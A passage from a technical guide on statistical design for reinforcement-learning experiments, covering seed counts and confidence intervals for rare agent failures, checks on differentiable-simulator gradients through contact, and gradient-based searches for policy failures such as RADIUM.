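upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The Wilson interval is an approximation that is often a little narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it for the share of 50 seeds that reach a certain stage of a task, and gives 0% to 7.1% when none do. Clopper–Pearson gives the same limits. If none of eight seeds reaches the stage, the upper limit is 32% with Wilson and 37% with Clopper–Pearson.

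The prices below assume each run takes 40 minutes on an A100, as ordinary training in the cheese mazes does. At the rental price used earlier, a run costs 90 cents.

| Runs | Highest plausible rate if no run is bad | Interval if 10% of runs are bad | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 0.3% to 45% | 7 | $9 |
| 20 | 17% | 1% to 32% | 13 | $18 |
| 50 | 7% | 3% to 22% | 33 | $45 |
| 100 | 4% | 5% to 18% | 67 | $90 |
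| 300 | 1.2% | 7% to 14% | 200 | $270 |

#### No bad runs among eight

Cheese in the Corner had eight seeds per condition, which would cost about $7 with ordinary training. If all eight agents go for the cheese, the true rate of corner-seekers could still be as high as 37%. With three seeds, as in Cheese on a Dish, the limit is 71%. Seeing no failures in so few runs shows at most that the method does not fail most of the time.

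Pooling runs from neighbouring conditions can strengthen the evidence. If a method produces no bad agents in eight runs at each of ten shares of distinguishing levels, there are 80 clean runs, and the average failure rate across those shares is probably below 4.5%. The rate could be higher at the smallest share, where failure is most likely. Fitting a smooth curve to the failure rate across shares also pools the runs, and it can locate a threshold with fewer runs than treating each share as a separate experiment.

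#### No bad runs among 300

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit falls to 1.2%. A researcher who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which lowers the limit to 1.0%. The experiment takes 200 GPU-hours and costs $270. This one-sided limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs and cost $2,700. That is affordable for a small maze agent but not for anything that takes days to train.

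#### Telling 10% from 20%

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change in training doubles the rate of corner-seekers from 10% to 20%. A power calculation gives the number of runs needed for a good chance of detecting this. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, introduced such calculations to many deep reinforcement learning researchers. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs per condition is roughly

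n = 7.85 × (variance in A + variance in B) ÷ difference²

where the variances are between runs. A run is either bad or not, so its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a rate of 10% and 0.16 at 20%. The formula gives 196, and a slightly more careful version gives 199. Two conditions therefore need about 400 runs, which take 267 GPU-hours and cost $360. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method, needs about 10% more.

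| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | Cost of both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 | $36 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 | $112 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | $358 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | $783 |

A handful of runs can be enough to demonstrate a failure for the first time, because large effects are easy to detect. Measuring how much a remedy helps can take hundreds.

#### Planning with average scores

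The same formula works for average scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning post-training, applies it to runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per condition, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. The formula requires the standard deviation between seeds, and using the spread between test questions would give a meaningless answer.

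A pilot experiment can provide an estimate of the standard deviation, but a small pilot estimates it poorly. With five seeds, the true value could plausibly be almost three times the estimate, and the experiment would then need eight times as many runs as planned. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance made too few runs a much less common problem.

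Training both methods with the same seeds and comparing them pair by pair can also reduce the number of runs needed, if seeds that help one method tend to help the other. The environment should have its own random number generator, separate from the agent's. Otherwise, networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values, and the two runs in a pair no longer get the same levels. The saving may be small. In Reveron-Fonseca's 30 pairs, the differences varied about as much as they would have between unrelated runs.

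#### Showing that two methods are equally good

Showing that two training methods perform alike requires an equivalence test, like the one used earlier to compare ports, and a few runs are rarely enough. Knopov and Shvai examined an earlier experiment like their own, in which two methods had nearly identical scores over two runs each. Given the variation in those runs, an experiment of that size had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were within the chosen margin of each other. Twelve runs per method would have given an 80% chance if the methods were identical.

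Comparing failure rates takes many more runs. If two conditions both have a true rate of 10%, it takes about 620 runs of each to show, with 80% power, that they differ by less than 5 points. Those runs cost about $1,100. A researcher who claims that a cheaper training method is "just as safe" should expect to pay about that much or accept a wider margin.

### Choices that distort the result

#### Picking the best seed

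If the scores of ten runs come from the same bell curve, the best is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so reporting only that run overstates the method's performance. Clary and colleagues add that choosing methods by their highest score favours erratic methods over good ones. Reporting maximum scores has affected published rankings. Agarwal and colleagues re-scored DER, an older Atari method, using maximum scores, as had been done for a newer method, CURL. DER came out far ahead of CURL's published results, although CURL had seemed better.

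Safety researchers may be tempted to pick the worst seed. If 10% of runs are bad, 20 runs will include at least one bad agent 88% of the time, and a video of that agent may be striking. The video proves that the failure can happen, but readers also need to know that the researcher trained 20 agents to find it.

#### Testing many conditions

The maze grid had eleven shares, three tasks and four adversarial methods. Comparing each method with ordinary training at every share in every task makes 132 comparisons. If no method had any effect, six or seven would still be expected to pass a 5% significance test.

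The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which makes each test much stricter. Telling 10% from 20% would then take about 490 runs per condition instead of 200. Naming one or two main comparisons before the experiment starts and labeling the rest as exploratory usually requires fewer runs. Reveron-Fonseca did this for the second half of the gridworld study, and also kept 64 mazes sealed until the analysis plan was final.

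#### Tuning one method more than another

Tuning is another way of picking a lucky result. Suppose a remedy does nothing, so 20% of agents turn out bad at every setting. A researcher who tries ten settings with ten seeds each has a 68% chance of finding at least one setting with no bad agents. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds would expose the mistake.

Tuning with few seeds can also rank methods incorrectly. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 papers that tuned four algorithms separately for each of six small tasks and then ranked them. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 7% to 54% of the papers, depending on the task. With 30 runs, it was still wrong 22% of the time on one task, and the errors nearly disappeared only at 100 runs.

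The comparison is also unfair if only the new method is tuned. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a test on a moon-landing task in which DQN, with settings tuned for another environment, looked much worse than a simple rival. Retuning DQN for the task improved it greatly. The CRAX team similarly found that changing one setting put three algorithms ahead of the previous leader. At a minimum, each method should get the same number of trial settings. In a safety study, each should also be tuned for the same outcome. If the researcher tunes the remedy to reduce failures and the baseline to increase reward, some of the apparent benefit will come from the tuning.

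#### Reading too much into a narrow interval

An interval over seeds describes one method in one environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could have used thousands of seeds to measure the threshold precisely in Cheese in the Corner and still been wrong about Cheese on a Dish, where it was ten times lower. Once the interval for one environment is fairly narrow, additional compute is better used on a second environment.

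A narrow interval around a difference doesn't show what caused it. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, agents with memory beat agents without it by 25 points and came out ahead with 29 of 30 seeds. Memory could have helped them remember the maze, or just count steps, since episodes had a time limit. When Reveron-Fonseca gave memory-free agents of the same size the current time step as an input, they came within 3.3 points of the agents with memory. This control showed that most of the gap came from tracking time, which more seeds would not have revealed.

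### What recent papers report

According to Agarwal and colleagues, five or fewer runs became common in deep reinforcement learning after the first DQN results on Atari, because five runs on each of more than 50 games took over 1,000 GPU-days. Fast simulators have weakened that excuse, but practice varies. Delfosse and colleagues used three seeds for most results in JAXtari, published in October 2026, even though training is fast. Running ten seeds instead of three on all 15 games would take another 56 GPU-hours and cost about $76, at the speed of their large pixel-based runs. They pool the games when they calculate intervals for robustness, as Agarwal and colleagues advise, but with three runs these intervals may well be too narrow.

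Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds, and the maze study used between three and eight. Reveron-Fonseca used 30 for each kind of agent and completed all 60 runs on a laptop's CPU in about six and a half hours. This is a small sample of papers, but it suggests that habit and the number of conditions affect the seed count as much as simulator speed does.

However many seeds a paper uses, it should include the result of every run, including the failures, so that readers can redo the analysis. If a behaviour appears in only some runs, one sentence can give most of the information: "In 3 of 20 training runs (15%, 95% interval 3% to 38%), the agent went to the corner in more than half of 500 test mazes." The paper should also state how many settings the researchers tried beforehand and whether the 20 seeds were new.

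## Getting gradients from a simulator and checking that they are right

The maze experiments used their simulator only to produce outcomes. Derivatives of those outcomes can help a researcher train a policy from fewer rollouts or search for situations where the policy fails. But the derivatives can be badly wrong without any error message, and averaging over more rollouts does not always reveal the problem.

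### Two estimates of the same gradient

Let θ stand for the numbers to be adjusted, such as a policy's weights, and let f(θ, w) be the outcome of one rollout with random noise w. The researcher wants to know how the average outcome over the noise, F(θ), changes with θ. After N rollouts, there are two ways to estimate this:

first-order estimate = (1/N) × sum of ∂f(θ, wᵢ)/∂θ

zeroth-order estimate = (1/N) × sum of (f(θ, wᵢ) − b) × wᵢ/σ²

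The zeroth-order formula covers the simplest case, in which Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts θ itself. The factor wᵢ/σ², called the score, comes from differentiating the logarithm of the probability of drawing θ + wᵢ. The estimate is positive if positive noise tends to come with better outcomes. The baseline b, often the outcome without noise, reduces the estimate's variance without changing its average. When the noise shifts a policy's actions instead, the score becomes a sum over the steps of the rollout.

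In a smooth system, the first-order estimate usually varies much less than the zeroth-order estimate. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 1,000 parameters, so the derivative with respect to each is 1. Differentiating any single rollout gives exactly 1. In the zeroth-order estimate, noise in the other 999 parameters also moves the outcome, so each rollout's estimate for one parameter has a variance of about 1,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 rollouts.

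However, a differentiated rollout takes more time and memory than an ordinary one. The backward pass takes as long as a few simulations and needs the states of the whole rollout in reverse order, according to *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable physics by Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026). Memory is therefore often the limit.

### The step-function example

A robot throws a ball at a wall. Let θ be how far above the top of the wall the robot aims. Each throw has Gaussian noise w with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome is 1 if the ball clears the wall, which happens when θ + w is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

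A tiny change of aim almost never changes whether a particular throw clears the wall, so every throw has a derivative of 0, and so does the first-order estimate. Yet aiming higher clearly helps. The average outcome is the probability of clearing the wall, and at θ = 0 its slope is

dF/dθ = 1 ÷ (σ√(2π)) = 1 ÷ (0.1 × 2.507) ≈ 3.99

The zeroth-order estimate is correct here. With no baseline, a throw that clears the wall contributes w/σ² and a miss contributes nothing. These contributions average 3.99 with a standard deviation of 5.8, so averaging 100 throws gives the gradient to within about 0.6.

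The average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average only if the outcome has no jumps. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) states this condition precisely and proves that the zeroth-order estimate does not need it. The paper also points out that when the outcome does have jumps, the wrong average derivative looks very reliable, because all the samples are equal and so their variance is zero.

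#### Replacing the step with a steep ramp

Many simulators replace jumps with steep but continuous curves. Suppose the outcome now rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of aims around the top of the wall. The first-order estimate is then correct on average. But a throw has a nonzero derivative only if its aim falls within that range, and narrowing the range makes such throws rarer and their derivatives larger.

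| Width of the ramp | True gradient at θ = 0 | Standard deviation of one throw's derivative | Chance that 100 throws all give 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 4.9 | almost none |
| 0.01 | 3.99 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 3.99 | 63 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 3.99 | 200 | 96% |
| 0 (a step) | 3.99 | 0 | 100% |

With a ramp 0.001 wide, two out of three researchers who ran 100 throws would get an estimate of 0 with no sign of uncertainty. Most of the others would get 10, from a single throw with a derivative of 1,000. It would take about 12,000 first-order throws to match the accuracy of 100 zeroth-order throws. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because the estimate is unbiased in theory but looks biased in any sample of ordinary size.

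Friction is a common source of such ramps. In the textbook model, the friction force jumps as an object starts to slide one way or the other. Simulators often spread this jump over a small range of speeds. A narrower range is more realistic but gives worse gradients.

### How sensitivities grow over a rollout

Like jumps, long rollouts can cause problems for gradients. The effect of an early action on the final state is the product of the sensitivities at each step. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.05, the change is about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps (1.05²⁰⁰). If each step multiplies it by 0.95, it shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size, and the gradient carries almost no information about early actions.

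A sensitivity of 17,000 can be correct but useless. It means that moving a swinging arm by a thousandth of a millimetre now moves it by 17 mm later. But moving the arm by a centimetre now cannot move it by 170 metres later, because the arm is too short. For changes large enough to matter, the average outcome may change gradually even though the derivatives of individual rollouts are huge and point in conflicting directions. On a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, Suh and colleagues found that the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order one as the rollout got longer. If outcomes stay within a fixed range, their upper bound on the zeroth-order variance grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

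Contact makes the growth worse, because a stiff collision can multiply a small change by far more than 1.05 in one step. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, prove that the gap between the two estimates is at most proportional to

H × (½ + Bᴴ⁻¹)

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest sensitivity of any step. At B = 1.05, cutting the rollout from 200 steps to 32 lowers this limit about 20,000-fold. They also measured the gap with 1,024 simulated shots of a ball at a wall, over 40 steps. It stayed small until the ball hit the wall and grew from then on.

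### Mixing the two estimators

Since each estimate fails in different places, Suh and colleagues combined them:

mixed estimate = α × first-order + (1 − α) × zeroth-order

The α that minimizes the variance is the zeroth-order variance divided by the sum of both variances. In the step example, this rule sets α to 1, which puts all the weight on the first-order estimate, even though it is wrong. The method therefore also lowers α when the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance, γ, after allowing for noise in the zeroth-order estimate.

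They compared the estimators on small physical tasks, adding the same kind of noise for each so that neither had a smoother problem to solve. In one task, a block pushes another towards a target over 200 steps. The first-order estimate learned faster when a soft spring modelled the contact, but the zeroth-order estimate learned faster when the spring was 100 times as stiff. In another task, a paddle with a 21-parameter policy had to bounce balls to a target. Policies trained with first-order gradients still missed many of the balls, while those trained with the zeroth-order or mixed estimate succeeded. The mixed estimate was only slightly faster than the zeroth-order one in this task, so its main benefit is that the researcher does not have to know beforehand which estimator suits the task.

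#### The 2026 re-examination

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues reran these experiments with the original code in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026). They confirmed that jumps make the first-order estimate inaccurate and that simple variance weighting does not fix it. But the 2022 method worked only when they tuned γ for each task, with values ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. On a wall task with 10 rollouts instead of 1,000, the old tolerance made the method discard the first-order estimate everywhere, even where it was accurate.

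Their replacement compares the spread of the derivatives with the spread of the outcomes. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, it uses the first-order estimate only if

variance of derivatives ≥ 1.4 × (variance of outcomes)/σ² − 2 × (average derivative)²

In the step example at θ = 0, half the throws succeed, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the right-hand side is 35. The derivatives have a variance of 0, so the test fails and the method falls back on the zeroth-order estimate. For a straight line with a slope of 1, the right-hand side is −0.6 and the test passes. The factor 1.4 comes from a setting that Onoda and colleagues used for every task, and varying it widely made little difference.

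They then tested whether this kind of bias matters in ordinary robot tasks, using CartPole, a one-legged Hopper and a four-legged Ant. They made contact 50 times stiffer than usual for Hopper and 10 times stiffer for Ant. First-order gradients alone struggled on Ant and did worse than zeroth-order gradients on Hopper. Variance weighting with a separate α for each time step and action dimension, and no check for bias, worked best on both Hopper and Ant. The 2022 method, even after tuning, did no better than ordinary variance weighting on Ant. They conclude that variance is the main obstacle in these tasks.

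The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because it rests on the success, in three tasks, of a method that ignores bias. The simulations also modeled contacts as stiff springs, so the forces changed steeply but continuously. Variance weighting at each step seems a sensible default for robots like these. A task with a pass-or-fail outcome, a sharp edge or a switch between sticking and sliding also needs the extra test.

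### When the derivative fits the program but not the physics

Without gravity, a ball starts 50 cm above the floor and moves down at 1 metre per second. It bounces without losing speed, and after one second it is back at 50 cm. If it starts 1 mm higher, it hits the floor a millisecond later and after one second is 1 mm below 50 cm, so the derivative of the final height with respect to the starting height is −1.

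A simple simulator with steps of a hundredth of a second reverses the velocity at the first step at which the ball is below the floor. Starting 1 mm higher usually doesn't change which step that is, so the simulated ball stays 1 mm higher throughout, and automatic differentiation gives +1. The bounce moves to the next step only when the start rises by a full centimetre, and that delay lowers the final height by 2 cm. Plotted against starting height, the simulated final height is a sawtooth whose teeth slope up while the overall trend slopes down. Smaller time steps shrink the teeth but don't correct their slope, so the gradient is still wrong.

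*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and compares it with spring-like contact. Splitting the step at the exact moment of impact corrects the gradient for the ideal bounce. With springs, the force changes continuously during the collision, so smaller steps do reduce the error. At the default step of two milliseconds, gradients from MJX fluctuated wildly when objects hit a hard floor. In a test with a bouncing cube, an integrator that takes smaller steps only where needed cut the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (Zhong, Han and Brikis, 2022) compared four ways of modelling contact and also found that the gradients were "not always correct".

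Solvers cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a simulator solves x = θ by starting from 0 and taking three steps, each covering half the remaining distance. It returns 0.875θ, so the derivative of the calculation it performed is 0.875, while the derivative of the exact solution is 1. Shu and colleagues note that engines differ in which derivative they return and that this is rarely stated.

### Remedies and what they cost

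#### Short horizons with a learned value function

The simplest way to stop sensitivities from compounding is to differentiate through fewer steps. Short Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC) differentiates through a window of about 32 steps and uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward beyond the window. The critic is smooth, so its derivative is well behaved. Georgiev and colleagues developed a version, AHAC, that adjusts the window length during training to avoid the stiffest contacts.

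AHAC earned 40% more reward than PPO across five walking and running tasks with ten seeds. On Ant, PPO still earned less than AHAC after three billion steps, about 100 times as many as AHAC used.

However, any effect beyond the window reaches the policy only through the critic, which may be inaccurate in situations that were rare in its training data. This matters if a failure develops slowly, for example when a bad step causes a fall 200 steps later. Cutting the window at contacts also discards the derivatives that measure how an action changes the collision itself.

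#### Softer contact

Another option is to make the physics smoother. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes a spring model in which the floor pushes back on a foot with a force proportional to how far the foot has sunk into it, plus a damping term. Softer springs give smoother gradients but less accurate physics.

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, measured how softening contact affects a simulated humanoid. Their simulator multiplies the contact force by 1/(1 + e^(−κd)), where d is how deep the foot is in the floor and κ sets the stiffness. If d is in metres, the multiplier for a foot 1 cm above the floor is 38% at κ = 50 and 5% at κ = 300. They trained policies for running, jumping, fighting and dancing at three values of κ, then ran each policy five times in MuJoCo. The robot fell in all 20 runs at κ = 50,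 in 16 at κ = 100, and in none at κ = 300. Training with smoother gradients had produced policies that depended on a soft floor. The same softening can distort a study's conclusions about which failures occur.

#### Averaging over nearby contacts

At κ = 300, ordinary SHAC made little progress because the gradients were too noisy. Aditya and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the gradient over ten slightly different collisions. When a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the robot, shifts the limbs in contact by about a centimetre, runs the copies for two control steps and averages their states.

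This method reached rewards similar to PPO's with less than a tenth of the samples. In MuJoCo it also followed the reference motion more closely in three of the four tasks. PPO had a slightly lower error on jumping, but its robot kept both feet on the ground.

The copies take extra computing time and memory, and Aditya and colleagues warn that a task with constant hard contact could need more computation than PPO. The number of copies and the size of the shifts need tuning. The averaging also changes the simulation itself, because the rollout continues from the average of the ten states.

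#### Changing only the backward pass

The simulator can instead keep its contact physics unchanged and use a smoother rule only when it calculates derivatives. *DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to hard contact in walking robots. A foot can be off the floor, stuck to it or sliding. The exact derivative is valid only while the foot stays in its current state, so for a stuck foot it doesn't show whether lifting or sliding would help.

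A foot moving straight up or down shows how the relaxation works. Let u be the speed at which the foot would leave the floor if the floor did not push back, v the speed at which it actually leaves, and p the floor's push, with v = u + p for a unit mass. Hard contact requires p × v = 0, meaning that the foot either leaves or gets pushed. In the backward pass, the relaxed rule is p × v = ρ for some small positive ρ, which gives

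dv/du = ½ × (1 + u/√(u² + 4ρ))

For a foot pressing down with u = −1, the exact derivative is 0. The relaxed derivative with ρ = 1 is 0.28, so the optimizer gets a signal that pulling up harder could free the foot. DiffContact relaxes friction in the same way, so the optimizer also gets a signal towards sliding.

Kim and colleagues trained a simulated 45 kg four-legged robot with three kinds of derivative, using ten seeds each. When the reward did not prescribe a gait, only training with the full relaxation produced a policy that could walk. Training failed with the exact derivative and with a version that relaxed only the vertical rule. To learn a trot, DiffContact needed 100,000 samples and 108 seconds with a single simulated robot, and the policy then worked on a real one. PPO needed at least 128 simulated robots, about ten million samples and 18 minutes. But differentiating takes more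 computation per sample, and with 64 simulated robots DiffContact took 17 minutes. These times come from a desktop computer with a ten-core CPU, and a GPU simulator might narrow the gap by generating PPO's samples faster.

So far the method handles only point-like feet on flat ground. Paulus and colleagues use a related approach for objects that are not touching. If a billiard ball misses its target ball, the exact derivative of the target's position is 0. They add a small force at a distance, in the backward pass only, to get a gradient that points towards a hit. Both methods produce gradients that differ from the simulator's true derivative by design, so an ordinary gradient check will report an error even when the code is correct.

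### A test procedure

A researcher can run four checks before relying on a simulator's gradients. Each should cover the situations the experiment depends on, including the moments just before contact, during contact and during sliding, because gradients are more likely to fail at these moments than in free motion.

#### Finite differences at several step sizes

The researcher picks a random direction in the space of parameters, moves θ a distance ε both ways along it with the same random key, and calculates

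(f(θ + ε) − f(θ − ε)) ÷ 2ε

This should match the simulator's gradient along that direction. It takes only two rollouts per direction, however many parameters there are.

The check needs more than one value of ε. If ε is very small, rounding error dominates. With 32-bit numbers and an outcome near 1, an ε of 0.000001 can give an error of about 0.06 from rounding alone, so 64-bit numbers are better for this check. If ε is large, the curvature of the outcome can cause error. A good result is close agreement over a range of ε values, such as 0.0001 to 0.01.

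Testing the bouncing ball with only a small step would miss a problem with the derivative. Moving the start by 1 mm usually gives a slope of +1, which matches the automatic derivative, but moving it by 10 cm gives −1. A sign change like this means that the derivative measures the slope of the sawtooth's individual teeth rather than the overall trend.

Disagreement at every ε may come from a bug, or the engine may be differentiating something other than what it ran. If the engine differentiates the equation but its solver stops before fully solving it, running more iterations should reduce the disagreement. For DiffContact, the tester can set ρ close to zero, which recovers the exact derivative as long as no foot changes between sticking, sliding and lifting.

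#### Comparison with the zeroth-order estimate

Finite differences test single rollouts, so in the step example they would almost always agree with the wrong answer of 0. Comparing the two estimators over 100 throws is enough to reveal the error. Both must use the same noise distribution, because changing σ changes the gradient they estimate.

With thousands of parameters, the zeroth-order estimate may be too noisy to be useful, but adding noise along one random direction at a time makes the comparison practical. A relaxed backward pass should also broadly agree with the zeroth-order estimate in this comparison, at least in sign, even though it fails the finite-difference check.

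#### Variance against horizon

Next, the researcher measures the variance of both estimates over rollouts of, say, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps. If the first-order variance grows by a constant factor for each extra ten steps, the sensitivities are compounding. If the sensitivities grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, the variance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every ten steps. A reasonable upper limit for the differentiated window is the length at which the first-order estimate becomes noisier than the zeroth-order one.

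Each measurement needs repeating with many more rollouts, because a small sample can miss rare, very large derivatives. When the ramp is 0.001 wide, the measured variance is usually 0 with 100 throws and about 4,000 with 10,000.

#### Harder contact

Finally, the researcher makes contact about ten times stiffer and repeats the first three checks. A spring ten times as stiff vibrates about three times as fast, so the time step should be about a third as long, or the simulation may become unstable. If the gradients at the same states now point in very different directions, the earlier ones depended on the softness of the floor.

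The trained policy needs the same treatment, preferably in a separate engine with harder contact, as in the humanoid experiment.

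## Using gradients to search for a policy's failures

An audit is a search for failures that nobody has thought to test for, unlike the humanoid policies' dependence on a soft floor. The researcher keeps the policy fixed and varies settings of the environment, such as the wind along a drone's route, the steering of a nearby car or the position of the cheese in a maze, to find ones that make the outcome bad. If the simulator is differentiable, the gradient shows how to change these settings to make the policy do worse.

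A wrong gradient does less damage in a search for failures than in training. The search produces a list of suspected failures, and the researcher can check each one by running it in the simulator without gradients. Bad gradients waste time and cause the search to miss failures, but this check prevents them from making a success look like a failure.

### What the backward pass saves

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) describes a method for finding and repairing a policy's failures. In one of its tasks, five drones fly to a goal while staying in radio contact, and 1,280 numbers describe the wind. An ordinary rollout took 0.033 seconds, and a rollout with derivatives took 0.054. Estimating the same derivatives by finite differences would take one ordinary rollout plus another for each of the 1,280 numbers, or about 42 seconds if they ran one after another. A GPU could run them in parallel,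 but that wouldn't reduce the total computation.

A search can work without every derivative by trying random changes and keeping the harmful ones. But with *d* parameters, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. That is 1/2 for four parameters and about 1/36 for the 1,280 wind parameters, so gradients should help most when the environment has many continuous parameters.

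### How RADIUM works

#### Weighing severity against likelihood

A search for the worst possible outcome would probably find a hurricane, which says little about the policy. A search for the most likely failure might return many versions of the same one. Dawson and colleagues instead draw samples from a distribution that favours conditions that are both plausible and harmful:

p_failure(φ) ∝ p(φ) × exp(−[J\* − J(φ)]₊)

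Here φ stands for the environment's parameters, p(φ) is how likely they are, J(φ) is the cost of the rollout, and J\* is the cost at which a rollout counts as a failure. The bracket [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 when it is negative, so it never falls below −1. The exponential is therefore small for safe rollouts, 1 at the threshold, and at most e (about 2.7) however high the cost.

The threshold in the five-drone task is 10. With invented likelihoods and costs, three kinds of wind would compare as follows:

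| Wind | Relative likelihood | Cost | Severity factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gust | 1 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Strong gust | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hurricane | 0.0001 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.0003 |

The search would return the strong gust most often and almost never the hurricane. It would also return many ordinary gusts that cause no failure, so the researcher has to check which samples pass the threshold. The result also depends on the units of the cost. If every cost and the threshold were ten times as large, ordinary gusts would almost disappear from the samples.

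#### Tempering

The failure distribution may have several separate peaks, such as one for crosswinds and one for headwinds, and a sampler that starts near one may never reach the others. Dawson and colleagues therefore multiply the bracket by a number τ that rises from 0 towards 1 during the search, so that the samples can spread out before the peaks become steep. When τ is 0, the sampler ignores the cost and draws ordinary conditions. With the setting they used for the drones, τ reaches 0.63 a fifth of the way through the search, 0.92 halfway and 0.99 at the end.

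#### Langevin sampling

At each step, the sampler proposes a new set of conditions:

φ′ = φ + ε × ∇log p_failure(φ) + random noise

The gradient moves the sample towards likely conditions and towards higher cost, though the effect towards higher cost fades once the cost is well past the threshold. The noise has variance 2ε in each parameter and keeps the samples from all collecting at one point.

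The sampler then accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [p_failure(φ′) × q(φ | φ′)] ÷ [p_failure(φ) × q(φ′ | φ)])

where q(b | a) is the probability density of proposing *b* from *a*. If it rejects the proposal, the sample stays where it is. Suppose a nearly discontinuous collision produces an enormous gradient and the proposal lands in absurd weather. The new conditions are very unlikely, so the sampler almost certainly rejects them. If the gradient is zero, the method becomes an ordinary random walk. Either way, given enough steps, the samples still follow the intended distribution, because the acceptance rule uses the actual cost of each rollout.

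#### Alternating search and repair

Once a researcher repairs a policy, the old list of failures is out of date, because the new policy may handle all of them and fail somewhere else. RADIUM therefore keeps a population of policies and a population of harmful conditions. Each round, it searches for policies close to the original that do well under the current conditions, then for conditions under which those policies do poorly. A researcher who only wants to audit the original policy can skip the repairs.

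### How much the gradients helped

Dawson and colleagues compared two versions of RADIUM, one with gradients and one without, against three other methods in 12 environments. Six environments had no cameras and involved drone formations, teams of robots searching for hidden robots, and power grids. The other six used camera images for driving, flying a drone through obstacles, or grasping objects. They ran each method with four seeds and tested each repaired policy on 1,000 random sets of conditions. All the methods had the same total number of simulated samples, except for one baseline that trains on a fixed set of random conditions.

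Without cameras, the gradient-based methods produced policies with fewer failures. Dawson and colleagues report that these methods achieved up to ten times lower cost than gradient-free methods and converged in as little as half the iterations.

The evidence for gradients was weaker on tasks with cameras. An older method that uses gradients to search for the worst case did no better than a gradient-free search based on reinforcement learning. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the renderer's gradients were poor because the image changes abruptly when one object passes in front of another. Both versions of RADIUM had low failure rates, and the gradient-based one did better on some tasks. The camera tasks also had only 4 to 30 environment parameters, so random search was at less of a disadvantage.

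Counting samples also overstates the benefit of gradients, because a rollout with derivatives takes longer than one without. In the camera-drone tasks it took about 4.6 times as long, so a search that needed half as many rollouts would still take more than twice as long. The ratio was 1.7 for the five drones and 1.1 for grasping.

The experiment measures search and repair together, so its results are hard to apply to an audit that only searches for failures. The gradient-based version used gradients for both, and the camera policies had between 64,000 and 266,000 weights, so better repairs could account for much of the benefit. The gradient-based version also had "quenching" rounds that the gradient-free version lacked.

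*Gradient-Informed Monte Carlo Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2025) compares the same two samplers on finding workable routes for spacecraft. With the random walk, 17% of samples met the constraints, compared with 63% with the Langevin sampler. Each gradient step took much longer, but the Langevin sampler still performed better overall. The paper searches for good trajectories instead of failures, but it tests the sampler without any policy repair.

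#### The smoothness condition

Dawson and colleagues prove that the number of steps the Langevin sampler needs to get close to the failure distribution grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The proof requires the gradient of the cost to change by at most L per unit change in the parameters. It also requires the log-likelihood of conditions to curve downwards at a rate of at least m, where m > L, far from typical conditions.

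For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, m is 1/σ², so a wider range of conditions requires a smoother cost. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness condition is hard to verify and does not hold for rigid contact. A pass-or-fail outcome also violates it. The theorem describes when fast sampling is possible, but few researchers will be able to use it to guarantee a particular audit.

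#### The hardware test

The team also tested a camera-based driving policy on a one-tenth-scale car. Failures that RADIUM had predicted in simulation also happened on the car. The team then ran the original and repaired policies under 20 random sets of conditions each.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated trials | Failures in 20 hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 5 (25%) |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 1 (5%) |

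The paper describes the repaired policy as five times safer, but this comes from a difference of four failures. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are 9% to 49% for the original policy and 0.1% to 25% for the repaired one. By Fisher's exact test, there would be an 18% chance of a difference at least this large if the repair had no effect. The evidence for an improvement in simulation is much stronger.

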